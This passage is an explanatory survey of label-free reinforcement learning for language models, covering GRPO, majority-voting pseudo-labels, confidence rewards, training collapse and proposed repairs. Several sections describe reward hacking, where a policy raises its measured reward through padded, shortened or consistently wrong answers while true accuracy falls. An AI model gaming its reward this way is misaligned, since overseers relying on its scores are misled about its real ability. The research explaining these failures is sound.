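# Label-free reinforcement learning with rewards grounded in text and in checkable answers

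## Reinforcement learning when no answer key exists

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program makes an attempt, receives a score, and changes so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large collection of documents. Reinforcement learning instead trains the model on its own output. For example, the model attempts a math problem many times, a checker compares each attempt with the known answer, and an update makes the correct attempts more likely. Label-free reinforcement learning uses the same loop without a known answer, so the score has to come from another source.

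### From prompt to update

Training starts from a *prompt*, written x, such as a math problem. The *policy*, written π_θ, is the language model being trained, and θ stands for its weights, which training adjusts. For each prompt, the policy defines a probability distribution over outputs. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, describe generation token by token. The model draws a token based on the prompt and everything written so far, appends it, and repeats until it draws an end marker or reaches its length limit. The complete output, including the reasoning and final answer, is a *rollout*, written y. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can yield different rollouts.

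The *reward* r(x, y) is a number assigned to a rollout, in the simplest case 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The procedure does not show the model correct solutions, so a policy that never produces a right answer has nothing to learn from. Liu and colleagues therefore measured, before any training, how often their models found at least one right answer in eight tries.

The usual target of training is the KL-regularized objective, which is the average reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a starting point:

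$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right]$$

Here π_ref is a frozen reference model, usually the policy as it was before reinforcement learning. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the log of the ratio between the policy's probability for a rollout and the reference model's, averaged over the policy's rollouts. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities diverge. The coefficient β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

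This objective has a known optimum, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) use as the basis for their analysis in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each rollout by e^(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the reference model is right 37.5% of the time and a right answer earns 1. With β = 1, the best policy is right 62% of the time. With β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the multiplier would be e^25, or about 72 billion, and the best policy would be right practically always. A penalty that small hardly limits where training can end up. The same multiplier would apply to a wrong answer if the reward favored it.

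To turn the objective into an update, an algorithm needs a baseline, because a reward of 1 carries little information on a problem that the model always solves. The older standard method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which replaces that network with simple arithmetic, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) adopted it for its reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of G rollouts for the same prompt (64 in DeepSeekMath), scores them all, and gives rollout i the *advantage*

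$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Every token in the rollout receives the same advantage. A positive advantage raises the probability of those tokens, and a negative one lowers it. A clipping rule limits how far any single update moves the policy.

For example, a model might produce eight rollouts for a problem whose right answer is 15, with five ending in 12 and three in 15. With an answer key, the three right rollouts earn a reward of 1 and the five wrong ones earn 0, so the group's mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375.

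| Final answer | Rollouts | Reward | Reward minus mean | Also divided by std (0.484) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 (right) | 3 | 1 | +0.625 | +1.29 |
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.77 |

The update moves probability from 12 to 15, although 12 was the more common answer. With an answer key, training can reinforce the correct answer even when most answers are wrong.

The division in the last column is optional. Liu and colleagues object that a lopsided group has a small standard deviation, so dividing by it gives very easy and very hard questions extra weight. Their variant, Dr. GRPO, drops this division. It also drops the division by rollout length, because dividing by length weakens the penalty for long wrong answers. A general overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), gives the same undivided formula. *What Broke & Why* (2026) makes a stronger claim, that the formula puts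 heavy weight on prompts that are almost decided and very little on contested ones. The actual effect is milder. Division multiplies the advantages by about 3 in a group split seven to one and by 2 in an even group. The lone odd rollout does get the largest advantage, 2.65 in size against 1 for each rollout in the even group, but summed over all eight rollouts, the even group still carries more weight, 8 against 5.3. In the worked example, the division changes no signs, and the undivided values of +0.625 and −0.375 are easier to follow.

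If all of a prompt's rollouts receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to that update. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) counted how often prompts did contribute in training with eight rollouts. Easy prompts contributed on 5.26 steps per run on average, and the hardest group on only 2.14.

### Verifiable rewards and the shortage of labels

*Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) for training in which the reward comes from checking the output. Earlier, reinforcement learning from human feedback used a reward model, a separate network trained to imitate human ratings. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct output and nothing otherwise. Whatever does the checking is called the *verifier*.

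The Tulu 3 training set held about 30,000 prompts. Roughly half were math problems, 7,473 from the grade-school set GSM8K and 7,500 from the competition set MATH. For these, the function extracts the final answer and compares it with a *gold label*, a reference answer known to be right and obtained independently of the policy. The other half were instructions with constraints that a program can test. The gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, while the 70-billion-parameter model, already at 93.5% on GSM8K, did not improve on that set.

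A trustworthy verifier changes the case for the KL penalty. Liu and colleagues argue that a reward model is accurate only near the text it learned from, so the policy must be kept close to that text, whereas a fixed rule stays accurate however the policy changes. They therefore set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero. *Tulu 3* reports that even with verified rewards, the average score over all evaluations typically fell as the policy moved further from its starting point. A math check does not protect the model's other skills. Without gold labels, the argument for dropping the penalty has to be made again for whatever replaces them.

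The labels also have to be right. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that deliberately wrong labels reduced performance by 8–10%, and that naturally occurring errors in a dataset of questions to translate into database queries reduced it by 6–12%. Modified training algorithms handled the wrong labels no better than basic GRPO. The experiments covered only math and database queries.

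Writing more labels has two problems, according to He and colleagues. It takes more human effort, and reliable answers are hard to get at all once models match or pass the experts in a specialized field. The effort is needed even though RLVR scores rollouts automatically, because every new task still needs its own answer or test, as Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*.

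Having experts prepare answers is expensive. According to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*, at least 300 people earned $100 an hour answering specialist questions for use in OpenAI's models. Each question took about two hours, or roughly $200, so a set the size of Tulu 3's would cost some $6 million. The comparison is rough, since these were long written answers and most answer keys hold a number or a phrase. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertised a higher rate, $400 an hour, to attorneys. There are also too few experts. In the Swedish business article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, published by Dagens PS, the chief executive of Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, claims that demand is three to four times what the company can supply.

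Public datasets show the same scarcity. *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them* (2026) traced over 99.7% of 1.45 million training items to 20 sources. Most of the datasets were variants of one another, and few added anything new. *Golden Goose* (2026) notes that the large collections that do add new material depend on human experts to curate and verify it.

Money helps less with the limits of expertise. Dagens PS describes a mathematician at the University of Leicester, Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve for two years, then gets an answer from the latest ChatGPT in half an hour. His experience suggests that hard problems can quickly stop being hard for models, and the answers to the harder problems that replace them are the most difficult to be sure of. But one man's experience proves little about labels in general, and he can presumably still judge the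 answers.

### Four places to find a reward

An unlabeled question has no reference answer to match, so large unlabeled collections cannot directly provide verifiable rewards (*DE-Venus*, 2026), and a method has to construct its own. He et al. classify these methods by the source of the reward. *Intrinsic* rewards depend only on the policy's own outputs or probabilities, and are based on either confidence or agreement. *External* rewards also depend on something outside the policy, either unlabeled data or a check that is easier than the task.

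A confidence reward gives a rollout a higher score when the policy assigns its tokens higher probability. One version averages the log-probabilities of the tokens. A rollout scores −0.11 if the model gave every token a probability of 0.9, and −0.69 if it gave every token 0.5. The more confident rollout gets the higher reward regardless of its answer. The hope is that more confident answers are more often correct.

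Agreement rewards similarly depend on repeated attempts tending to agree on the right answer. The common form, *majority voting*, treats the most frequent final answer among several rollouts as correct. This unconfirmed answer is called a *pseudo-label*. In the group of eight above, 12 becomes the pseudo-label, so the five wrong rollouts receive the reward, and further training can entrench the error.

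An *unlabeled corpus* is a body of text that people collected without adding questions, answers or ratings for the training. With such data, the text itself supplies the target. The trainer cuts a document off mid-sentence, has the policy reason about what comes next, and rewards it if its guess matches the next word in the document. That word was fixed before training began, so the policy's confidence in a different word doesn't change the target.

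The remaining family uses the *generation–verification asymmetry*: for some tasks, checking a proposed answer takes less work or is more reliable than producing a right one. For example, finding a formula whose derivative is x cos x takes some skill. Once the policy proposes x sin x + cos x, a program can compare the derivative of that formula with x cos x at a few points, so nobody needs to have solved the integral beforehand.

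He et al. consider external rewards more promising than intrinsic ones for long training runs. They argue that an intrinsic reward can draw only on information already in the model, while the supply of text keeps growing and a compiler's checks do not become less reliable as the model improves. This is still more a prediction than an established result, because most of their experiments concern intrinsic rewards and they call their evidence on external ones preliminary.

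Researchers also disagree about how to classify borderline cases. Yang and colleagues divide rewards beyond human evaluation into those derived from the model, those anchored in an available reference, and those grounded in an environment, such as a program's execution or a game's outcome. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses a model to grade proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose. He and colleagues list it under generation–verification asymmetry, next to proof checkers, while Yang and colleagues place it with evaluators that apply human criteria. A trained model that judges proofs can be wrong in ways that a proof checker cannot, so a label such as "external" does not by itself establish how far to trust the verdict.

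### What "unlabeled" leaves in place

He et al. define their subject as learning from substitute rewards obtained without human effort. Taken literally, that is too strong, because people wrote the documents in an unlabeled corpus and other people chose which ones to include. Nemotron-CrossThink, one of the methods classed under unlabeled data, turns questions and answers from the web into multiple-choice items. People wrote those answers, though not for the training run.

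Majority voting also depends on human work, because it needs questions. In their experiments, He and colleagues took these from DAPO-17k, an existing set of math problems for RLVR. People who assemble such a set choose problems with a definite answer that a program can extract and compare. Many ordinary requests have no such answer, so majority voting doesn't work on them.

People also have to build checkers, which is expensive. In a newsletter post for the research group Epoch AI, Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks and settings in which models practice. Yang and colleagues suggest considering how far each piece of human work can be reused. An answer written for one problem is useful only for that problem, which makes it close to ordinary labeling, while the rules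 of a game or a proof language, once built, can score any number of new attempts.

Researchers also need gold labels to check whether a model trained without them has improved. He et al. tested their label-free runs on competition problems with known answers. Without those answers, they would have seen only the reward, which kept rising in their majority-voting runs while accuracy fell.

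## Majority voting and how it reinforces its own errors

The best-known version of majority voting comes from *TTRL* (2025), in which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues trained language models on the questions of a test without using its answers. The name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, because the model practices on the same questions that researchers later use to score it. For N rollouts with final answers a_i, the pseudo-label â and the rewards r_i are:

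$$\hat a=\arg\max_a\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_i=a],\qquad r_i=\mathbb{1}[a_i=\hat a]$$

The symbol 𝟙[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The rest is ordinary GRPO. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) follows the original recipe, using 64 rollouts for the vote and 32 of those for the update.

In the earlier group of eight rollouts, voting gives these rewards:

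| Final answer | Rollouts | Voting reward | Reward minus mean | Same, with an answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 5 | 1 | +0.375 | −0.375 |
| 15 (right) | 3 | 0 | −0.625 | +0.625 |

When the group contains only two distinct answers, a wrong vote exactly reverses the correct update. The average reward is also higher, at 0.625, than the 0.375 the answer key would give, so someone watching only the reward would think this group was doing well.

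Where the majority is right, voting gives the same rewards as an answer key, and models often gain a lot from it. *TTVS* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the average score on four math and science benchmarks from 31.7% to 54.0% for Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter open model from Alibaba, and from 39.5% to 46.0% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Zuo and colleagues claim that a trained model can beat the majority vote it was trained on, and that it comes close to a model trained on the test's true answers.

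Some of this gain may have little to do with reasoning. Bai and colleagues, who cut outputs off at 3,072 tokens, found that Qwen3-4B scored 10.0% before training on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. Liao and colleagues, who cut outputs off at 2,560 tokens, found that it scored 0.0%. A model that reaches the limit too early gives no final answer, so training can raise its score just by teaching it to finish in time. Earlier work cited by He and colleagues traces the first gains from such rewards to learning the correct output format.

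### How the leading answer gains share

He and colleagues, whose lead authors include Zuo, worked out where the voting reward leads if training continues. Let p be the probability that a rollout ends in the majority answer. With the voting reward, the multiplier e^(r/β) in the optimal policy is e^(1/β) for rollouts that end in the majority answer and 1 for all others, so after rescaling the new share is

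$$p^{*}=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+(1-p)},\qquad\text{which means}\qquad\frac{p^{*}}{1-p^{*}}=e^{1/\beta}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Each round that reaches its optimum therefore multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). Nothing in the formula depends on which answer is true. Suppose that β = 1, so the factor is about 2.72, and that a wrong answer leads with 40% of the probability while the right one has 30%:

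| Round | Leading answer (wrong) | Right answer | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

After three rounds, a group of eight rollouts contains no right answer about three times in four. More than half the time, all eight agree on the same wrong answer. A unanimous group contributes nothing to training, so it does not correct the policy's error. Concentrating probability on answers the policy already favored is called *sharpening*.

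The compounding in the table depends on each round taking the current policy as its new reference model. If the reference stayed frozen at the starting policy, the optimum with β = 1 would remain at 0.64. A strong KL penalty can therefore restrain the compounding, but it equally limits improvement on prompts where the vote is right. DeepSeekMath's coefficient of 0.04 is too small to restrain the compounding, even with a frozen reference.

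From the one-round formula, He and colleagues derive a theorem that assumes the majority answer stays the same in every round and its share p always rises. Under these assumptions, p converges to 1, and the gap shrinks geometrically at the rate e^(−1/β). In the limit, the policy gives only the initial majority answer, and the different ways of reaching it keep their original relative probabilities.

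The second assumption, as stated, is too weak to guarantee that the share converges to 1. Real training takes one gradient step per round, which covers only a fraction η of the distance from p to p*. A share that goes 0.40, 0.50, 0.55, 0.575 and so on, with each increase half the last, rises forever but never passes 0.60. The proof in the paper's appendix uses a stronger condition, that η never drops below some fixed positive minimum, and the share does converge to 1 under that condition. Two inequalities in the proof are reversed, but the result still holds because the share never falls below its starting value, so the gap to 1 shrinks by at least a fixed proportion each round. The paper's stated convergence rate holds only if every step reaches p*. For β = 1, the gap near the end then shrinks by 63% per round, but by only about 6% if each step covers a tenth of the distance.

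He et al. tested the two assumptions on four MATH-500 problems, training on one at a time with 1,024 rollouts per step. At the first step, the most common answer to each problem appeared in between 7% and 15% of the rollouts. An answer can win the vote with such a small share if the other answers are scattered. After 50 steps, the same answers appeared in between 98.5% and 99.8% of the rollouts, and they had led throughout. Training on thousands of problems with eight rollouts each is a harder test of the first assumption, because a small sample often produces a different winner and an update for one problem also changes the answers to others.

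### Wrong majorities and unlucky samples

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate the effect of a small sample from the deeper problem of a policy whose most likely answer is wrong. They define the *population majority* as the policy's most likely answer, and the *sampled majority* as the most common answer among the m rollouts drawn. A pseudo-label can be wrong because the population majority is wrong, which they call population-majority bias, or because the population majority is right but the sampled majority differs from it, which they attribute to finite-rollout variation.

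For questions with two possible answers, let B be 1 if the population majority is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V be the probability that the sample picks the other answer. The probability U of a wrong pseudo-label is then

$$U=B+(1-2B)\,V,\qquad V\le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

where ρ is the proportion of rollouts that are right. If the policy's favorite is right, U equals V, and drawing more rollouts drives the error toward zero. If the favorite is wrong, U equals 1 − V, and more rollouts drive the error toward certainty.

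Suppose 30% of rollouts are right. With 64 votes, V is at most e^(−5.12), or 0.6%, so the wrong answer wins at least 99.4% of the time. With eight votes, the wrong answer wins outright only about 81% of the time, the right answer wins about 6%, and the rest are ties. Extra votes make the error more consistent and remove the occasional sample that would have rewarded the right answer.

Wang and colleagues derive a bound on the error of a model trained on voted labels. The fraction of prompts with a wrong population majority enters the bound as a separate term, which does not shrink with more rollouts or more prompts. Their exact formula covers only two-answer questions, where an answer needs more than 50% of the votes to win. On an open-ended math problem, a right or wrong answer can lead with a much smaller share.

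Liao and colleagues measured how often the majority answer is wrong on MATH-500, on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and on AIME 2024. The share of wrong majorities rises sharply with difficulty, so voting is least reliable on the problems from which a model has the most to learn. *RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2025) drew 64 rollouts for each of a large set of competition problems. The right answer often appeared among the 64 but lost the vote, and accuracy dropped sharply when the winning answer had few votes.

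Labels can also get worse as training proceeds. In *R-Zero* (Huang et al., 2025), one model writes questions and another learns to answer them, with majority votes as labels. The accuracy of those labels fell from 79% to 63%, but the feedback loop may not be the only cause. According to He et al., the question writer is rewarded most when the solver's confidence is near 50%, which pushes it toward questions on which votes are less reliable.

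### What happens in long training runs

In their main experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k using either voting or gold labels as the reward. They tested the results on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, averaging over 32 attempts per problem. At first, voting matched gold-label training and in places did better. Later, the voting reward kept rising while test accuracy and the proportion of rewards that agreed with the gold labels both fell. *Reward hacking* is raising the measured reward without improving at the task, and *collapse* is the stage at which true accuracy falls sharply while the reward stays high.

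To test whether better settings would prevent this, the researchers varied the sampling temperature, the update batch size, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts. Some choices delayed the decline considerably, but performance eventually got worse under almost every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data. He and colleagues conclude that collapse is a fundamental limitation of intrinsic rewards rather than an engineering problem. The tuning results support this conclusion for long runs on a large dataset, though most of them came from a single small model. The researchers also found that runs on very small datasets stayed stable.

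The starting model makes a large difference to when training fails. With the same reward and data, Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, failed by step 40. Qwen2.5-1.5B was giving almost no correct rewards by step 200, while a model of the same size that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with gold labels. He and colleagues therefore propose using the collapse step to choose a model for reinforcement learning, which takes less than a fifth of the tokens of a full comparison. They define collapse as the point at which fewer than 1% of the voting rewards match the gold rewards, so although they describe the measure as needing no gold labels, anyone without labels would have to detect that point in some other way.

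In a harsher test, the researchers drew eight rollouts for each of 1,024 prompts, computed the majority answers once, and made 1,024 updates with those fixed rewards. The voting reward reached its maximum of 1.0 even as accuracy on all three benchmarks dropped to zero. The wrong votes may not explain the whole drop in accuracy, because so many updates from one stale batch might damage a model even with correct labels.

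He et al. also trained on 25 randomly chosen MATH-500 problems, one at a time. They tracked the model's greedy answer, the one it gives when it always picks the most probable next token. After 100 passes, the greedy answer had changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, training made the model's already likely answers more likely. This experiment used a confidence reward rather than voting, so it supports the idea of sharpening but does not directly test the voting loop.

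Wang and colleagues give the clearest example of this loop. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where its pseudo-labels were almost all wrong from the start. Agreement among its rollouts rose toward 100%, the labels stayed wrong, and test accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero. The drop was larger on 1,351 math questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, where TTRL took the same model from 39.5% to 10.9%. The same procedure raised the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 72.4% to 76.1%. Wang and colleagues scored every run at its last checkpoint, because choosing the best checkpoint would hide a later decline.

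Voting can also fail outside competition math. Liao and colleagues used it on logic puzzles about two characters who each either always lie or always tell the truth, and accuracy fell from 52.1% to 48.6%.

Average scores can hide losses on individual problems. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked each problem through training in three models. It classified 44.5% of problems as ones the models could already solve and kept solving. Accuracy fell on another 21.6%, and only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. This suggests that TTRL mostly makes models more consistent on problems they could already solve.

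The size of the damage is less certain. Lin and colleagues count 53.8% of MATH-500 problems as degraded for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, yet they report that the model's score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. If the model had lost all ability to solve the degraded problems, its final score could not have exceeded 46.2%. Its accuracy on many of them must have fallen without reaching zero, so the abstract's phrase "corrupted from correct to incorrect" is too strong.

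Lin and colleagues found that, among the problems this model eventually got worse at or never solved, the right answer at first won the vote about 58% of the time. By the last third of training, it almost never won. They call the early period, while the right answer can still win the vote, the *extinction window*. The convergence theorem does not predict this reversal, because it assumes that the first majority keeps its lead. Part of the damage must therefore have a cause other than a wrong first majority, such as an unlucky sample or updates made for other problems. Lin and colleagues suspect that updates from hard problems erode performance on easier ones.

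### Confidence rewards fail in other ways

Rewards based on confidence also sharpen the policy, but the policy can exploit each one in a different way. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four of these rewards and with majority voting, tuning each method separately.

One of the four uses the probability of the whole output as its reward, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Ten tokens at 0.9 each give 0.35, while twenty give 0.12, so a shorter output scores higher even when every token is equally probable. Trained this way, the model wrote answers that were too short. He and colleagues expect that averaging over length would remove most of this bias.

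With averaging, a model can instead raise its reward by adding predictable text. Suppose it writes ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each, for an average log-probability of −0.69. Adding 90 repetitive tokens that it can predict almost perfectly raises the average to about −0.07 without changing the answer. Two rewards based on entropy, which measures uncertainty about the next token, average over the output in this way, and both led to repetitive text.

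The fourth, self-certainty, measures how far the model's distribution over next tokens is from uniform. It deteriorated slowly, as majority voting did. Voting avoids the other two failures because it compares only final answers, so it doesn't directly reward short or padded responses. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, with five models and six benchmarks, an entropy reward collapsed in 11 of 30 runs and TTRL collapsed in three.

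### Repairs that stay inside the vote

Many proposed fixes start from the observation that a vote discards information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) formalizes this with an inequality stating that a rollout's voting reward carries no more information about its true reward than the rollout itself does. Any score calculated from the rollout alone would satisfy the same inequality, so the inequality does not establish how much information a vote loses or whether that information would help.

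RESTRAIN, the method of Yu and colleagues, treats every answer in the group as a possible label, calculates the GRPO loss for each, and gives more weight to the losses for frequent answers. In the group of eight, weights proportional to the votes would be 5/8 for 12 and 3/8 for 15. The combined advantages are then +0.094 for each rollout ending in 12 and −0.156 for each ending in 15. The update is only a quarter as strong as under plain voting, but it still favors the wrong answer, as it will whenever the wrong answer has the larger weight.

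RESTRAIN further penalizes prompts where even the leading answer has too few votes. It sets all their rewards to zero and lowers the advantage of every rollout, on the assumption that all the rollouts are wrong. It also scales each prompt's updates by how strongly the model's answers agreed before training. This weight stays fixed, so growing agreement during training cannot increase it. But if the model's initial answers strongly agree on a wrong answer, the prompt keeps a large weight for the whole run.

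RESTRAIN performs much better than TTRL. Over six benchmarks, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 42.2% with TTRL, 51.0% with RESTRAIN and 51.4% with gold labels. RESTRAIN came this close to gold labels largely because of one science benchmark, on which it scored 80.9% and gold-label training scored 73.7%. Gold labels led by 2.9 points on the four math benchmarks, and by 3.8 points over all six with a second model. Still, much of plain voting's shortfall here came from giving weak majorities too much weight, which a better use of the same votes can correct.

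Wang and colleagues designed their method, PC-Dr.DPO, to address finite-rollout variation. It builds on direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of outputs and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. In PC-Dr.DPO, the preferred outputs are the rollouts that match the pseudo-label. When the vote is close, the method concentrates on pairs in which the policy already ranks the preferred output higher, which makes the update more cautious. It matched or beat the best competing label-free method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. On the MMLU-Pro questions where TTRL had fallen to 10.9%, it reached 45.3%.

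That caution does not apply when most of the votes agree on a wrong answer. A wrong answer with 95% of the votes still gets an almost full update. When all the rollouts for a prompt agree, PC-Dr.DPO also stores them, and if a later vote disagrees, it uses them to move the model back toward the stored answer. In one test this raised final accuracy from 56.3% to 58.4%, but if the stored answer is wrong, it makes the error harder to correct. On AIME 2025, PC-Dr.DPO collapsed with two of the five models, including the Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct model whose labels were nearly all wrong.

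Lin and colleagues' method, TTRL-Guard, is meant to act before the right answer disappears. It tracks the *flip rate*, how often the majority answer to a problem changes from one step to the next. While the majority answer keeps changing, TTRL-Guard shrinks the rewards and gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes. In the group of eight, the answer 15 would qualify for this small reward if the majority answer had been changing often enough. If a contested problem later settles on one answer, TTRL-Guard randomly skips some of the updates on that problem.

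This raised the average over four math benchmarks from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. Lin and colleagues find the method most useful when 30% to 70% of a model's initial answers are right, since there are few right answers to preserve near 0% and few errors to repair near 100%. The flip rate also falls when the right answer wins, so it cannot be used to tell whether a settled vote calls for leaving the problem alone or for stopping.

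Other fixes change the questions or the standard for accepting a label. Bai and colleagues have the model rephrase each problem and pool the votes across versions, which raised Qwen3-4B's average from TTRL's 54.0% to 61.5%. This can reveal an answer that depends on the wording, but not a misconception that leads to the same wrong answer in every version. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a positive label only when agreement is strong, and adds negative labels to rule out unlikely answers. The strict threshold removes many unreliable labels, but it still accepts wrong answers when agreement on them is strong.

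All of these methods share a limit. If two problems produce identical vote counts throughout training, any rule that uses only those counts must treat them alike, whatever its weights or thresholds, even if the leading answer is right in one and wrong in the other. Wang and colleagues therefore say that population-majority bias is generally impossible to identify without outside supervision, and do not try to correct it. Liao and colleagues use evidence from outside the vote by giving extra weight to rollouts whose answers match a computer program's result.

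## When wrong votes do little harm

The feedback loop of majority voting works on one problem at a time, so on its own it could at best make a model's single answers as accurate as its original majority vote. Some models do better. He et al. drew 1,024 rollouts per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training, and the majority answer was right on 50.8% of the problems. After TTRL, 68.1% of the model's single answers were right. They give the test as AIME 2024, but the survey *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) cites 40.2% for this model on that test after TTRL, so the label may be a mistake. Whichever test it was, the model must have abandoned wrong majority answers on some problems, which the feedback loop alone cannot explain.

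*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains such results by looking at the whole batch, the set of prompts that one update combines. Each prompt contributes a gradient, a direction in which to change the weights, and training adds up these gradients and changes the weights once. Because all prompts share the weights, the other prompts' gradients also change the output for any one prompt. In batches of 64 to 128 prompts, a prompt's own gradient accounted for 0.09% to 0.83% of the change in its output.

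These percentages understate the prompt's own influence because the measure grows with the square of the step. In one test, making the step ten times as long increased the measured change in output about 100 times. On a linear scale, 0.09% becomes 3% and 0.83% becomes 9%. The influence is also much larger in small batches, where it was between 3% and 30% with eight prompts, even on the squared scale.

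In a large batch, the other prompts can outweigh a wrong vote. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 prompts. Wilson and colleagues estimate that the voting update still raised the probability of a right answer on 82% of them.

### Shrinkage, misdirection and coherence

Let G_gold be the batch update that an answer key would give, and G_mv the update that voting gives on the same rollouts. Wilson and colleagues split the voting update into a part along the gold update and a part perpendicular to it:

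$$G_{\mathrm{mv}}=(1-\lambda)\,G_{\mathrm{gold}}+E_\perp,\qquad R_\perp=\frac{\lVert E_\perp\rVert}{\lVert G_{\mathrm{gold}}\rVert}$$

*Shrinkage*, λ, is the fraction of the gold update missing from the voting update. *Misdirection*, R_⊥, is the size of the voting update's component perpendicular to the gold update, relative to the size of the gold update. Moderate shrinkage only slows learning, while misdirection changes the model in ways that training on the answer key would not.

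Random errors mainly shrink the expected update. Suppose each gold reward flips with probability ε. A right answer then has an average reward of 1 − ε and a wrong one has an average of ε, so the gap between them falls from 1 to 1 − 2ε. With 20% of rewards flipped, the expected update is 60% as large and points in the same direction. The flips also add noise, which largely cancels in a big batch because it differs from prompt to prompt.

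*Error coherence*, ρ_e, measures how far the errors of different prompts point the same way. It is 0 if their directions are unrelated and 1 if the errors are identical. For a batch of B prompts, of which a fraction ε have wrong majorities, the misdirection is

$$R_\perp^2=\varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here s_e is the typical size of the perpendicular error on a prompt with a wrong vote, s_g is the typical size of a prompt's gold gradient, and ρ_g is the coherence of the gold gradients. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of their number, while the sum of gold gradients that share a direction eventually grows in proportion to their number. The errors therefore become relatively smaller as the batch grows. If the errors also share a direction, their sum eventually grows at the same rate as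 the gold sum, and misdirection never falls below ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

For example, suppose half the prompts have wrong votes, errors and gold gradients are the same size, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to a value that Wilson and colleagues measured:

| Prompts in the batch | Misdirection if errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0) | Misdirection if errors are shared (ρ_e = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
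| 256 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 2,048 | 0.11 | 0.51 |

With unrelated errors, misdirection keeps falling toward zero. With shared errors, it levels off at 0.50.

An update with low misdirection can still do harm, because the formula leaves out shrinkage. In the earlier group of eight rollouts, the wrong vote exactly reversed the correct update. If every prompt in a batch were like that, misdirection would be zero even though the model would move in exactly the wrong direction.

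Wrong votes usually do less harm on open-ended math problems, because rollouts that are wrong tend to give different answers. Suppose two of eight rollouts end in 12, one ends in the right answer, 15, and the other five end in five different wrong answers. The pseudo-label, 12, is wrong, but those five rollouts still correctly earn 0. According to Gupta and Joshi, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were right at the start of one TTRL run, but 92% of the rewards were right.

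### Comparing the two updates

To measure misdirection, Wilson and colleagues stored a compressed gradient for every rollout, which let them calculate the update that any reward would have produced from the same rollouts. They compared the directions of two updates using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones.

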